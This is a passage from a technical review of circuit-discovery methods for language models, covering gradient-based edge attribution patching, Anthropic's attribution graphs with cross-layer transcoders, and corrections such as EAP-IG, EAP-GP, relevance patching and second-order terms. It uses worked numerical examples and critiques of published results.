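The second pathway is therefore the weakest part of the account of the agreement circuit. The ablations support the claim that subject-number features and clause-boundary features both matter, but this is a claim about nodes. The evidence that one group passes information to the other through attention, which is a claim about edges, comes from the edge scores and a plausible reading of the labels.

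### An attempt to explain predictions in GPT-2 small

David, writing on the forum LessWrong, applied the algorithm to GPT-2 small and reported a negative result. He wanted circuits that explain why the model predicts a particular next word in ordinary text, and he used no corrupted prompt. He scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's loss. Apart from the sign, this estimates the effect of setting the feature to zero. He then computed edges between the highest-scoring features and corrected them for indirect routes, including one through attention and then the MLP, a route that GPT-2 has and Pythia lacks.

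For each of five prompts, he looked at the feature with the largest score and the words it promoted.

| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) | Closing parentheses; forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan | Various last names for Michael |
| Make America Great | Again | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question | "Question" |
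| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello | Code |

David counted only the parenthesis and "question" features as matching the prediction. He then followed the strongest edges into each of these two and found two upstream features with no clear meaning and one that promoted casual exclamations. He called these edges "not illuminating" and concluded that such autoencoders, each of which approximates the model at one point, cannot be chained into full explanations.

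Five prompts are a small sample, and the count depends on judgement, since a feature for last names that follow "Michael" is arguably a good match for "Jordan". David also didn't compare any edge score with the exact edge effect. The scores could be accurate even though the upstream features are hard to interpret, so the result is evidence about how useful the edges are as an explanation, but little evidence about the quality of the gradient estimate.

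The lack of a corrupted prompt seems to have been part of the problem. Two of the three upstream features, including the one for casual exclamations, were the same for both prompts, although a closing parenthesis and the word "question" have little in common. Setting a feature to zero measures its entire effect, including any effect it would have on almost any text. With a matched prompt, a feature that is equally active on both inputs has an activation difference of zero, so all its outgoing edges score zero. Marks and colleagues used matched prompts for the agreement circuit, but they also set features to zero for the classifier and for thousands of automatically discovered behaviours.

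David thinks the solution is to change the dictionaries. He points to later work at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders, whose learned features stand in for the MLPs' computation and can write to several layers at once.

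## Freezing attention, normalisation and nonlinearities as well

The cross-layer transcoders that David points to are part of a method that uses stop-gradients both to cut the indirect routes between two nodes, as before, and to hold parts of nonlinear operations at their current values. Freezing these parts makes the remaining route linear, so the edge's value is exact for the frozen model, though it can be wrong for the original.

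### Holding one factor constant

Many nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply a signal by a factor that depends on the signal itself. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size. An attention head multiplies each value vector by an attention weight, which depends on the queries and keys. SiLU, an activation function in many recent models, outputs $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ grows. A stop-gradient on the factor makes the backward pass treat the step as multiplication by a constant.

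For SiLU at $x = 2$, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary slope is 1.09, because raising $x$ also raises the factor, while the frozen slope is 0.88. Either can be the better estimate:

| Change in $x$ | True change in output | Ordinary gradient | Factor frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 to 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
| 2 to 1 | −1.03 | −1.09 | −0.88 |

The frozen estimate is exact when $x$ falls to zero, because the output is then zero whatever the factor is. When $x$ moves only to 1, the frozen estimate's error is more than twice that of the ordinary gradient.

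Normalisation involves a similar trade-off. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream with a vector of the same length at right angles to it, the denominator doesn't change, so freezing it gives the exact answer. The ordinary gradient instead predicts the sum of the old and new normalised vectors. But if a patch makes the stream 10% longer without changing its direction, normalisation cancels the change. The ordinary gradient correctly predicts no effect, while the frozen estimate predicts a 10% larger output.

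Kramár and colleagues think freezing the denominator would probably help most when the patched node is the residual stream itself, but they did not test this. Their reason is Nanda's observation that clean and corrupted activations tend to have similar lengths but may point in different directions. A single head or neuron usually changes the stream much less. For small enough changes, the ordinary gradient is more accurate, because freezing gives the wrong slope whenever part of the change is parallel to the residual stream vector.

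### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), freezes these factors for another reason, which is to make the inputs to each sparse feature add up exactly. A researcher can then read off how much each earlier feature contributed. The paper calls the resulting graphs attribution graphs.

MLPs are the main obstacle because, with sparse autoencoders, an edge into a feature of the MLP's output has to pass through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. A transcoder avoids this by taking the MLP's input and predicting its output directly. Each transcoder feature computes one dot product with the stream and applies a threshold, so an upstream feature affects the input to that threshold linearly.

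Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \operatorname{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU outputs zero for inputs below a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged.

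They trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test prompts were all ones that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

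Transcoders that write to several layers produce shorter graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which cross-layer transcoders replaced with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may hide real steps. The single-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and if the original model has the same interaction, the cross-layer graph misses it.

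### Building the graph for one prompt

The calculation starts from the original model's run on a single prompt:

1. Store the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Compute the transcoder features that are active at each layer and token position.
3. Add the difference between each true MLP output and its reconstruction as a constant error term.
4. Hold the attention patterns and denominators at their stored values.

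Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model. On this prompt, it produces the same activations and logits as the original model, and the only nonlinearities left are the features' thresholds. The nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output logits.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

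$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, e_t$$

The vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction $t$ reads. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the Jacobian between the points in the residual stream where $s$ writes and $t$ reads, with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The stop-gradients on the MLP outputs remove routes through other features, and those on the attention patterns and denominators make the direct route linear.

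An edge in this graph includes the routes through attention heads, because the heads are not nodes. Each head on a route multiplies the signal by its frozen attention weight and by its value and output matrices, and $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ sums over all such routes. As with autoencoder features, one backward pass from the input of $t$ gives the edge weights from every source.

Because everything before the threshold is linear, the input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges:

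$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

In the local replacement model, setting $s$ to zero along this edge lowers the input to $t$ by exactly $A_{s \to t}$. In the original model, the same change would also alter the normalisation denominators and perhaps the attention patterns. The original MLP neurons may also respond differently from the transcoder features, even though both give the same output on the unmodified prompt.

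The graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To find the suppressed features, they had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

### From a feature's input to the model's output

An edge in an attribution graph measures something different from an edge score in edge attribution patching:

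| | Edge attribution patching | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison for the source | Its value on a corrupted prompt | Zero |
| Effect measured on | The final metric | The downstream feature's input |
| Routes after the downstream node | All included | None included |
| Attention and normalisation | Respond to first order | Frozen |

A large edge into $t$ therefore doesn't show that $t$ matters to the output. To check whether it does, a researcher has to follow the paths from $t$ to the output and multiply the weights along each one.

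Suppose $t$ receives +4 from $s$, −3 from $p$ and +1 from $q$, so its input and activation are both 2. The logit receives +6 from $t$ and −2 directly from $s$. Each unit of $t$'s activation adds 3 to the logit, so the path from $s$ through $t$ contributes $4 \times 3 = 12$, and the direct edge brings the total to 10. In the frozen model, removing $s$ would therefore lower the logit by 10. But in the original model, the input to $t$ without $s$ is −2, so its activation is 0. The logit loses 6 from $t$ and gains 2 from the direct edge, so it falls by only 4. The value of each edge is exact in the frozen model, but a prediction over several steps can still be wrong if a component crosses its activation threshold.

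For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues use a different quantity, which they call influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total for its target. In the example, $s$ supplies half of the input to $t$, $t$ supplies three-quarters of the input to the logit, and $s$ supplies the remaining quarter directly. The influence of $s$ on the logit is therefore $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

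$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

Influence is useful for ranking, but it no longer indicates whether a feature raises or lowers the logit. The default settings keep nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the logits. They typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

### Why attention goes where it does

The most serious omission is the calculation that determines where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". An induction head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". The attribution graph for Haiku contains edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features, but nothing in it explains why the model attended to "Sally".

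As an invented example, suppose a head gives "Sally" an attention weight of 0.9 and the resulting edge has a value of 4.5. If removing the first "Aunt" lowered the weight to 0.1, the contribution would fall to 0.5. Most of the signal would then depend on the first "Aunt", but the graph has no edge for that influence. Edge attribution patching on attention heads does include edges into queries and keys, so it can at least estimate such an effect.

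The gap can hide an entire interesting computation. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

An earlier study, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, suggests a way to fill the gap. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the embeddings and attention outputs of GPT-2 small and transcoders on its MLPs. With the attention scores fixed, each feature's input is again a weighted sum of earlier features. The equations in their main text omit layer normalisation, which must also be held constant for the sum to be exact.

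They then break down the attention scores separately. Before the softmax step turns scores into weights, a head's score from position $i$ to position $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key, and both depend linearly on the stream. Apart from terms for errors and token positions, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{p,q} f_{i,p}\,f_{j,q}\;\big(d_p^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\,d_q\big)$$

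Here $f_{i,p}$ is the activation of feature $p$ at position $i$, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices.

Ge and colleagues applied this to a sentence that mentions "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", GPT-2 small has to predict "M". With attention fixed, one feature for "M" at its first occurrence supplied 35.0% of the activation of a feature that promotes the right answer, and seven related features supplied another 33.0%. Most of this passed through an induction head in layer 5. The largest contributions to that head's attention score came from pairs that matched a "Web" feature at the current token with a "preceded by Web" feature at the first "M". A layer 2 head that attends to the previous token had produced the "preceded by Web" feature. Together, the two calculations explain what the model copied and why the induction head attended to the first "M".

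The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Ameisen and colleagues add that several heads may share one attention calculation, so studying each head separately could mislead. Some of the same researchers returned to the problem in *Tracing Attention Computation* (Kamath and colleagues, 2025). According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), that paper adds autoencoders on attention outputs or the residual stream.

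### Removing low-scoring nodes during the backward pass

Ge and colleagues also use stop-gradients to choose a circuit. The usual procedure scores every node and then discards those below a threshold, but the scores of the remaining nodes still include routes through the discarded ones. Their hierarchical attribution stops the gradient at a low-scoring node as soon as the backward pass reaches it, so the scores of earlier nodes exclude routes through it. On 20 prompts from the names task, the circuits it selected consistently recovered more of the logit than circuits of the same size from the usual procedure.

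Ge and colleagues measure that recovery without running the model again. In a linear graph, the scores of the nodes that have no inputs add up to the output, so the sum for those that remain gives the circuit's share. They consider this an advantage because other components cannot compensate for removed ones, whereas they did when Wang and colleagues knocked out the copying heads. But the sum describes only the linear graph and does not test how the original model behaves without the removed nodes.

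A share of this kind can exceed 100%. Ge and colleagues traced a feature that is active inside square brackets and found that an earlier feature supplied 104.1%, 102.6% and 314.2% of its activation at three tokens. Other inputs, such as a feature for the closing bracket, subtracted the excess.

### Open models and individual neurons

circuit-tracer is an open-source library that implements Anthropic's procedure for models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. It freezes attention patterns and normalisation factors and supports both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. By default, it attributes from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. A user can also choose another function of the logits, such as the difference between two of them, which allows a closer comparison with edge attribution patching.

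Arora and colleagues apply the same idea to Llama 3.1 8B without a transcoder. Their nodes are individual MLP neurons, which avoids reconstruction error but means that gradients must pass through the neurons' nonlinearity. They freeze the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and the $\sigma(x)$ factor in SiLU. Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of signals. For a product $xy$, gradient times activation credits $xy$ to each signal, twice the output in total, so they halve the gradient at each product. These rules come from relevance patching.

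They tested the chosen neurons in the original model, with nothing frozen, on the subject–verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues used. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and replacing those neurons with their average values removed almost all of the behaviour. The method takes one backward pass, while the averaged-gradient method it outperformed takes ten.

For edges, Arora and colleagues first compute the effect of a source neuron $s$ on a target neuron $t$, then rescale it by the target's own score. With zero as the comparison value, the target's activation cancels, which leaves

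$$\text{flow}(s \to t) = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_t},$$

where both derivatives come from the frozen model. Apart from the sign, this is the edge score of edge attribution patching with zero in place of the corrupted activation.

Their comparison also tests the effect of cutting indirect routes separately. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gives up to 500,000 possible edges per example, and computed edges with and without stop-gradients on the MLPs in between. The version with stop-gradients selected circuits better than both the version without them and averaged gradients. It reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. The paper describes this as 10% of the candidates, although it would be 20% of 500,000.

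Like the faithfulness test of Marks and colleagues, this test evaluates nodes more than individual edges. A neuron is removed from the circuit only when all its incoming or all its outgoing edges are removed, and the evaluation, as the paper defines it, replaces only the activations of removed neurons. The test therefore shows that direct edges are a better guide to which neurons to keep.

### Interventions in the original model

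An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues check it by changing features in the original model and measuring the downstream effects. For the problem 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has separate pathways for the final digit and the approximate size of the answer. Reversing the sign of the features for a final digit of 6 suppressed the final-digit pathway and left the other mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. Reversing the features for a final digit of 9 gave 91, although by the same logic the answer should have been 92.

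They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence the graphs predicted was 0.72. This supports using influence to find connections worth testing, but a rank correlation is weak evidence that the predicted sizes are right.

In another experiment, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the size and direction of the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The researchers suspect that the frozen denominators explain much of the error in size, because the original model rescales a disturbed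 stream and the replacement model does not.

Successful interventions on direct edges are less informative than they appear because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, such edges are "nearly forced" to pass. If attention is frozen in the experiment too, changing what $s$ writes changes the input to $t$ through the same fixed weights they used to calculate the edge. A more informative test is whether the change in $t$ then has the predicted effect on later features and the output.

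Researchers have repeated one of Anthropic's best-known examples in other models. To complete a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Hanna and colleagues found Texas features in Gemma-2-2B, multiplied their activations by −4, and set California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original activations. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. For the same question, Arora and colleagues sorted 23 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B into six groups. Scaling any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer.

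These experiments are good evidence that the features and neurons represent an intermediate step. They are weaker evidence for the edge values, because the changes were much larger than those the edges describe. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its activation to change the output, whereas the graph's comparison is with zero. They also kept attention patterns fixed, so their experiments could not reveal any effect a feature has by redirecting attention.

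## Where the gradient estimate goes wrong and how it is corrected

On the docstring task, edge scores agree poorly with exact edge effects. Syed and colleagues computed both for the edges of their four-layer model and found an $R^2$ of 0.27, so the scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which they inferred that the scores overstate the importance of edges about twofold. But scatter alone lowers the slope. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation (here 0.52) times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the scores and the exact effects must have had nearly the same spread. The scores were therefore about the right size overall but often wrong for individual edges.

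The outliers that Syed and colleagues examined were all edges from the token or position embeddings. For these edges, they moved the signal gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and plotted the metric. The curve bent downwards, so its tangent at the clean end overestimated the metric at the corrupted end. In one case, corrupting the edge slightly raised the logit difference, but the score predicted a larger rise. They suspect that a mixture of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model. The model has no MLPs, so the curvature must come mostly from attention and layer normalisation.

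This 2023 result covers one task on a very small model. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on six tasks, including the names and greater-than tasks. They found that edge scores estimate exact effects poorly there too.

### Curvature, saturation and flat metrics

Let $\mathcal{L}(t)$ be the metric when the signal on one edge has moved a fraction $t$ of the way to its corrupted value. A Taylor expansion separates the exact edge effect into the edge score and what the score leaves out:

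$$\mathcal{L}(1) - \mathcal{L}(0) = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}'(0)}_{\text{edge score}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}''(0) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

For the edge $u \to v$ in the three-node example, the metric changes by $-3t + t^2$. The edge score of −3 and the second-order term of +1 sum to the exact effect of −2.

The curvature could come from the patched component's own nonlinearity or from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang compared the two for MLP neurons in three model families. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the scores with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than with no correction. A researcher therefore can't tell how reliable a neuron's score is from the neuron alone.

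Saturation is an extreme case, in which the slope at the clean input is close to zero although the patch has a large effect. It is common in attention, because the softmax that turns scores into weights is flat when one weight is near 1. Suppose a token's attention score is 6 above the combined score of the other tokens, which gives it a weight of 0.998. If the corrupted query lowers this margin to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope at the clean input is only 0.0025, so the estimated change is −0.020. If the metric changes by 3 per unit of this weight, the true effect is −2.63 and the estimate is −0.06.

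The gradient can also overestimate the effect. At a margin of 0, the weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, so the gradient estimate for raising the margin by 8 is an increase of 2 in the weight. But the weight can rise by at most 0.5, because its maximum is 1.

MLP neurons can saturate in the same way as the sparse features that are off on the clean prompt. When a neuron is saturated, ReLU has zero slope, while smoother activation functions such as GELU have a small slope.

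Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, any smooth metric that measures distance from the clean output has zero gradient at the clean run, so every edge gets a score of zero. Near the clean run, such a metric typically grows with the square of the disturbance, so the effect is entirely in the higher-order terms that the edge score leaves out. Node scores can also be distorted by cancellation between paths, which GradDrop tries to reduce.

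### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues correct saturated attention by calculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query $q$, with $a_k$ for the attention weight on position $k$, the corrected node score is

$$\hat I_{\text{QK}}(q) = \sum_k \big(a_k(q_{\text{corr}}) - a_k(q_{\text{clean}})\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_k}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}.$$

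In the numerical example, the weight change now has its true value of −0.878, so the estimate is −2.63. The score for an edge from $u$ to the query replaces $q_{\text{corr}}$ with the query that the head would compute if only $u$'s contribution to its input changed.

Correcting keys takes more computation, because a new key at one position changes the attention weights of every later query. The computation for the obvious method grows with the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues give a version that grows only with the square. Correcting all query and key nodes, which they call the QK fix, takes less computation than two extra forward passes. Correcting edges takes more than correcting nodes because each upstream node produces a different query or key. This is why the computation for those edges rises by the factors of 8 and 107 given earlier.

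Attention nodes in Pythia-12B were ranked by exact effect and by node score, using the prompt pair about Barcelona and Beijing. Many of the important nodes that the score ranked too low were queries and keys that changed the attention weights substantially. The QK fix recovered more of these nodes than GradDrop did. But it corrects only for saturation in the softmax that the query or key feeds directly, so saturation in later layers still causes errors.

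### Averaging the gradient

A more general remedy is to average the slope over the whole move from the clean to the corrupted value. With the switch $\alpha_{uv}$ defined earlier, and every other switch left at 0,

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{uv}}\,d\alpha_{uv} = \mathcal{L}(\alpha_{uv}=1) - \mathcal{L}(\alpha_{uv}=0) = I(u \to v).$$

This integral is the exact edge effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. For $u \to v$, the slope is $-3 + 2t$, which averages to −2. The average includes the steep part of the curve, so the result is correct even when the curve saturates or the gradient at the clean input is zero.

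The integral is of little practical use for a single edge because estimating it takes several forward and backward passes, while one patched run measures the edge's effect exactly. The ten-point average that Marks and colleagues used for sparse features saves computation by moving all the nodes of one layer component together. The nodes' scores then add up to the exact effect of patching the whole component, but each node's score includes interactions with its neighbours. The number of passes still grows with the depth of the model.

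Hanna and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It leaves the edges alone and interpolates the input embeddings. With $z$ for the clean embeddings, $z'$ for the corrupted ones and $K$ steps, the score is

$$\hat I_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = \left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x_v}\mathcal{L}\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{K}(z - z')\Big)\right] \cdot (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

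Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, and the same passes are used for every edge in the model. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as the ordinary method.

But changing the embeddings also changes every node in between, so EAP-IG doesn't estimate the integral along a single edge. In the three-node example, where $u$ is the only input, setting $u$ to $s$ makes the intermediate node $m$ equal to $-s^2/2$ instead of its clean value of −0.5. The gradient at $v$'s input is then $2 + 2s - s^2$, which averages to 2.67 as $s$ goes from 1 to 0. The EAP-IG score of $u \to v$ is therefore −2.67 in the limit of many steps, while the exact edge effect is −2.

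| Edge | Edge score | Integral along the edge | EAP-IG, many steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $u \to \mathcal{L}$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $u \to v$ | −3 | −2 | −2.67 |
| $u \to m$ | +4 | +2.25 | +1.92 |
| Sum | 0 | −0.75 | −1.75 |

The exact effect of patching $u$ is −1.75. The integrals along the edges match the exact edge effects, but they add up to only −0.75. The EAP-IG scores don't match the exact edge effects, but they add up to −1.75 because the slopes along $u$'s outgoing edges sum to the full slope of the metric with respect to $u$ at every point on the path, and integrating that slope gives the total change. EAP-IG thus divides the interaction between the two routes among the edges, while the integral along one edge leaves it out.

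This property holds only for the interpolated input. The exact effect of patching $m$ is +2.25, but the EAP-IG scores of its two outgoing edges add up to +1.83, which is further off than the ordinary node score of +2. The scores also depend on the number of steps. With five steps, the scores of $u$'s three edges are −1, −2.76 and +2.32, which add up to −1.44.

The measurements on GPT-2 small are similarly mixed. On each of the six tasks, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact edge effects, higher than that of ordinary edge scores. But their average error was only slightly smaller, and not on every task. Ordinary scores ranked the full list of edges more accurately, while EAP-IG was closer to the exact ranking only among roughly the top 50 edges. These results are compatible because a few edges with large effects can dominate a correlation, while thousands of edges with tiny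 effects dominate a comparison of full rankings.

One badly ranked edge can make a circuit unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness with the formula given earlier, but they replaced the signal on every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value instead of setting nodes to their averages. On subject–verb agreement, circuits chosen by ordinary edge scores had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges, because the scores had ranked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. A faithful circuit needs this edge, and EAP-IG ranked it high. On the names task, however, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by exact effects quickly passed 0.8.

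EAP-IG also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the gradient is nonzero at the interpolated inputs. But interpolation may not be the main reason EAP-IG succeeds, because a simpler method that averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted runs did about as well on five of the six tasks. Adding the gradient from the corrupted run is often enough to detect an important edge that looks unimportant from the clean run alone.

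### Choosing a different path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that EAP-IG suffers from saturation as well. For one edge on the names task, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method lets the model's response determine the path. Starting from the clean activation $\gamma_0$, each step moves in the direction that most reduces the squared difference between the current output and the output at the corrupted activation:

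$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j}\big\lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(u_{\text{corr}})\big\rVert^2$$

Here $G(\gamma)$ is the model's output when the activation is $\gamma$. The edge score is the average gradient at $v$'s input over the points on this path, multiplied by the change in $u$. Each point requires an extra forward and backward pass.

The table gives the faithfulness of circuits that keep 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges, and the time each method took.

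| Method | Names task | Time | Greater-than | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The gain on the names task is large, but the explanation for it is less convincing. The metric doesn't change along a flat stretch of the path, so that stretch should add nothing to the integral. It causes trouble only when too few sample points fall on the steep part, and more steps would solve that without a new path.

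EAP-GP also differs from an integral along its own path, which would multiply each gradient by the step taken at that point. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line change in $u$. Every step has length 1, and the update rule doesn't ensure that the path reaches the corrupted activation. The scores therefore aren't guaranteed to add up to any exact effect. Faithfulness sometimes fell with more than five steps, although an approximation to an integral should become more stable as steps are added. The results support using EAP-GP to select circuits more than they support using it to estimate the exact edge effect.

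### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Relevance patching, a method from 2025, needs no additional passes. It multiplies the change in $u$ by a propagation coefficient $\rho$ instead of the gradient:

$$\hat I_{\text{rel}}(u \to v) = \rho_{x_v} \cdot (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

One backward pass computes the coefficients under the rules that Arora and colleagues adopted for Llama, which include freezing the attention weights. These rules make a signal's contribution proportional to its size. As the SiLU example showed, this can predict the effect of a large change better than the local slope does, but it can be less accurate for a small change.

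The rules can't repair saturated attention. If the attention weights are constants, every edge into a query or key scores zero, however large its effect. Relevance patching therefore suits questions about what heads copy and MLPs compute, while the QK fix suits questions about where heads attend. Zhang and Wang list relevance patching and EAP-GP among the methods that improve the faithfulness of circuits. For single components, they propose adding the second-order term to the score:

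$$\hat I_2 = \hat I + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the component's activation, and $H$ contains the metric's second derivatives with respect to that activation. Node $u$ in the example has a score of 0, but its corrected estimate is −2, close to the exact effect of −1.75. When the change is too large for one step, the method splits it into several steps and corrects each of them.

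The correction was tested mainly on attention heads. The table shows the mean error, as a percentage of the range of exact effects, for the five components with the largest exact effects.

| Model and task | Node score | Second order | Second order, five steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
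| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

The correction can greatly reduce the error, as it does for GPT-2 small and Llama, but a single step more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M. On the factual task, most of the error remained even with five steps.

A more serious objection is that the second-order correction takes more computation than exact patching. One backward pass gives the ordinary scores of all components, but the second-order term needs two backward passes for each component, because each has its own $\delta$. Patching a component exactly takes one forward pass. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only components whose second-order term is large relative to the score, but finding those components requires calculating the term for all of them.

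### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

If an exact measurement takes less compute than a second-order correction, it makes sense to build the correction from exact measurements. Zhang, Zheng and Wang do this for nodes in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026). They observed that the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt, so an offset calculated from a small sample can improve the estimates for the rest.

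Their main experiment covers the MLP neurons of one layer at a time, of which Gemma-2-9B has 14,336, and allows 256 exact measurements per layer. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the node score of every neuron and divide the neurons into eight equal groups by absolute score.
2. Measure 64 neurons exactly, drawn equally from the eight groups.
3. Take the median difference between exact effect and node score in this sample.
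4. Measure the 192 highest-scoring neurons outside the sample, and add the median to the scores of all unmeasured neurons.

With the correction, the average error on the three tasks was 17% to 26% lower in Gemma-2-9B, and 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, than with the comparison method, which uses the same running time to measure only the highest-scoring neurons. The correction's running time includes the time needed for the sample. The errors in the node scores were small even without the correction. In Gemma, they added up to between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total size of the exact effects, and the correction reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%.

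The experiment also supports the objection to second-order corrections. On the names task, adding the second-order term for 256 neurons took 18.7 seconds per layer and left an error of 1.32%, while measuring the highest-scoring neurons took 2.6 seconds and left an error of 1.29%.

A separate experiment used errors measured on earlier prompts to correct the estimated average effects of attention heads over new prompts. On a factual task, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but on the names task it raised the error by 52% in one of them. Where the correction helps, it takes an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the earlier measurements used. For a typical circuit study of a few hundred prompts, measuring the highest-scoring heads directly is usually a better use of computation.

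All these experiments test neurons and attention heads rather than edges. The same formula would apply to edges, but separate experiments would be needed to show whether their errors share a sign often enough for a common offset to help.

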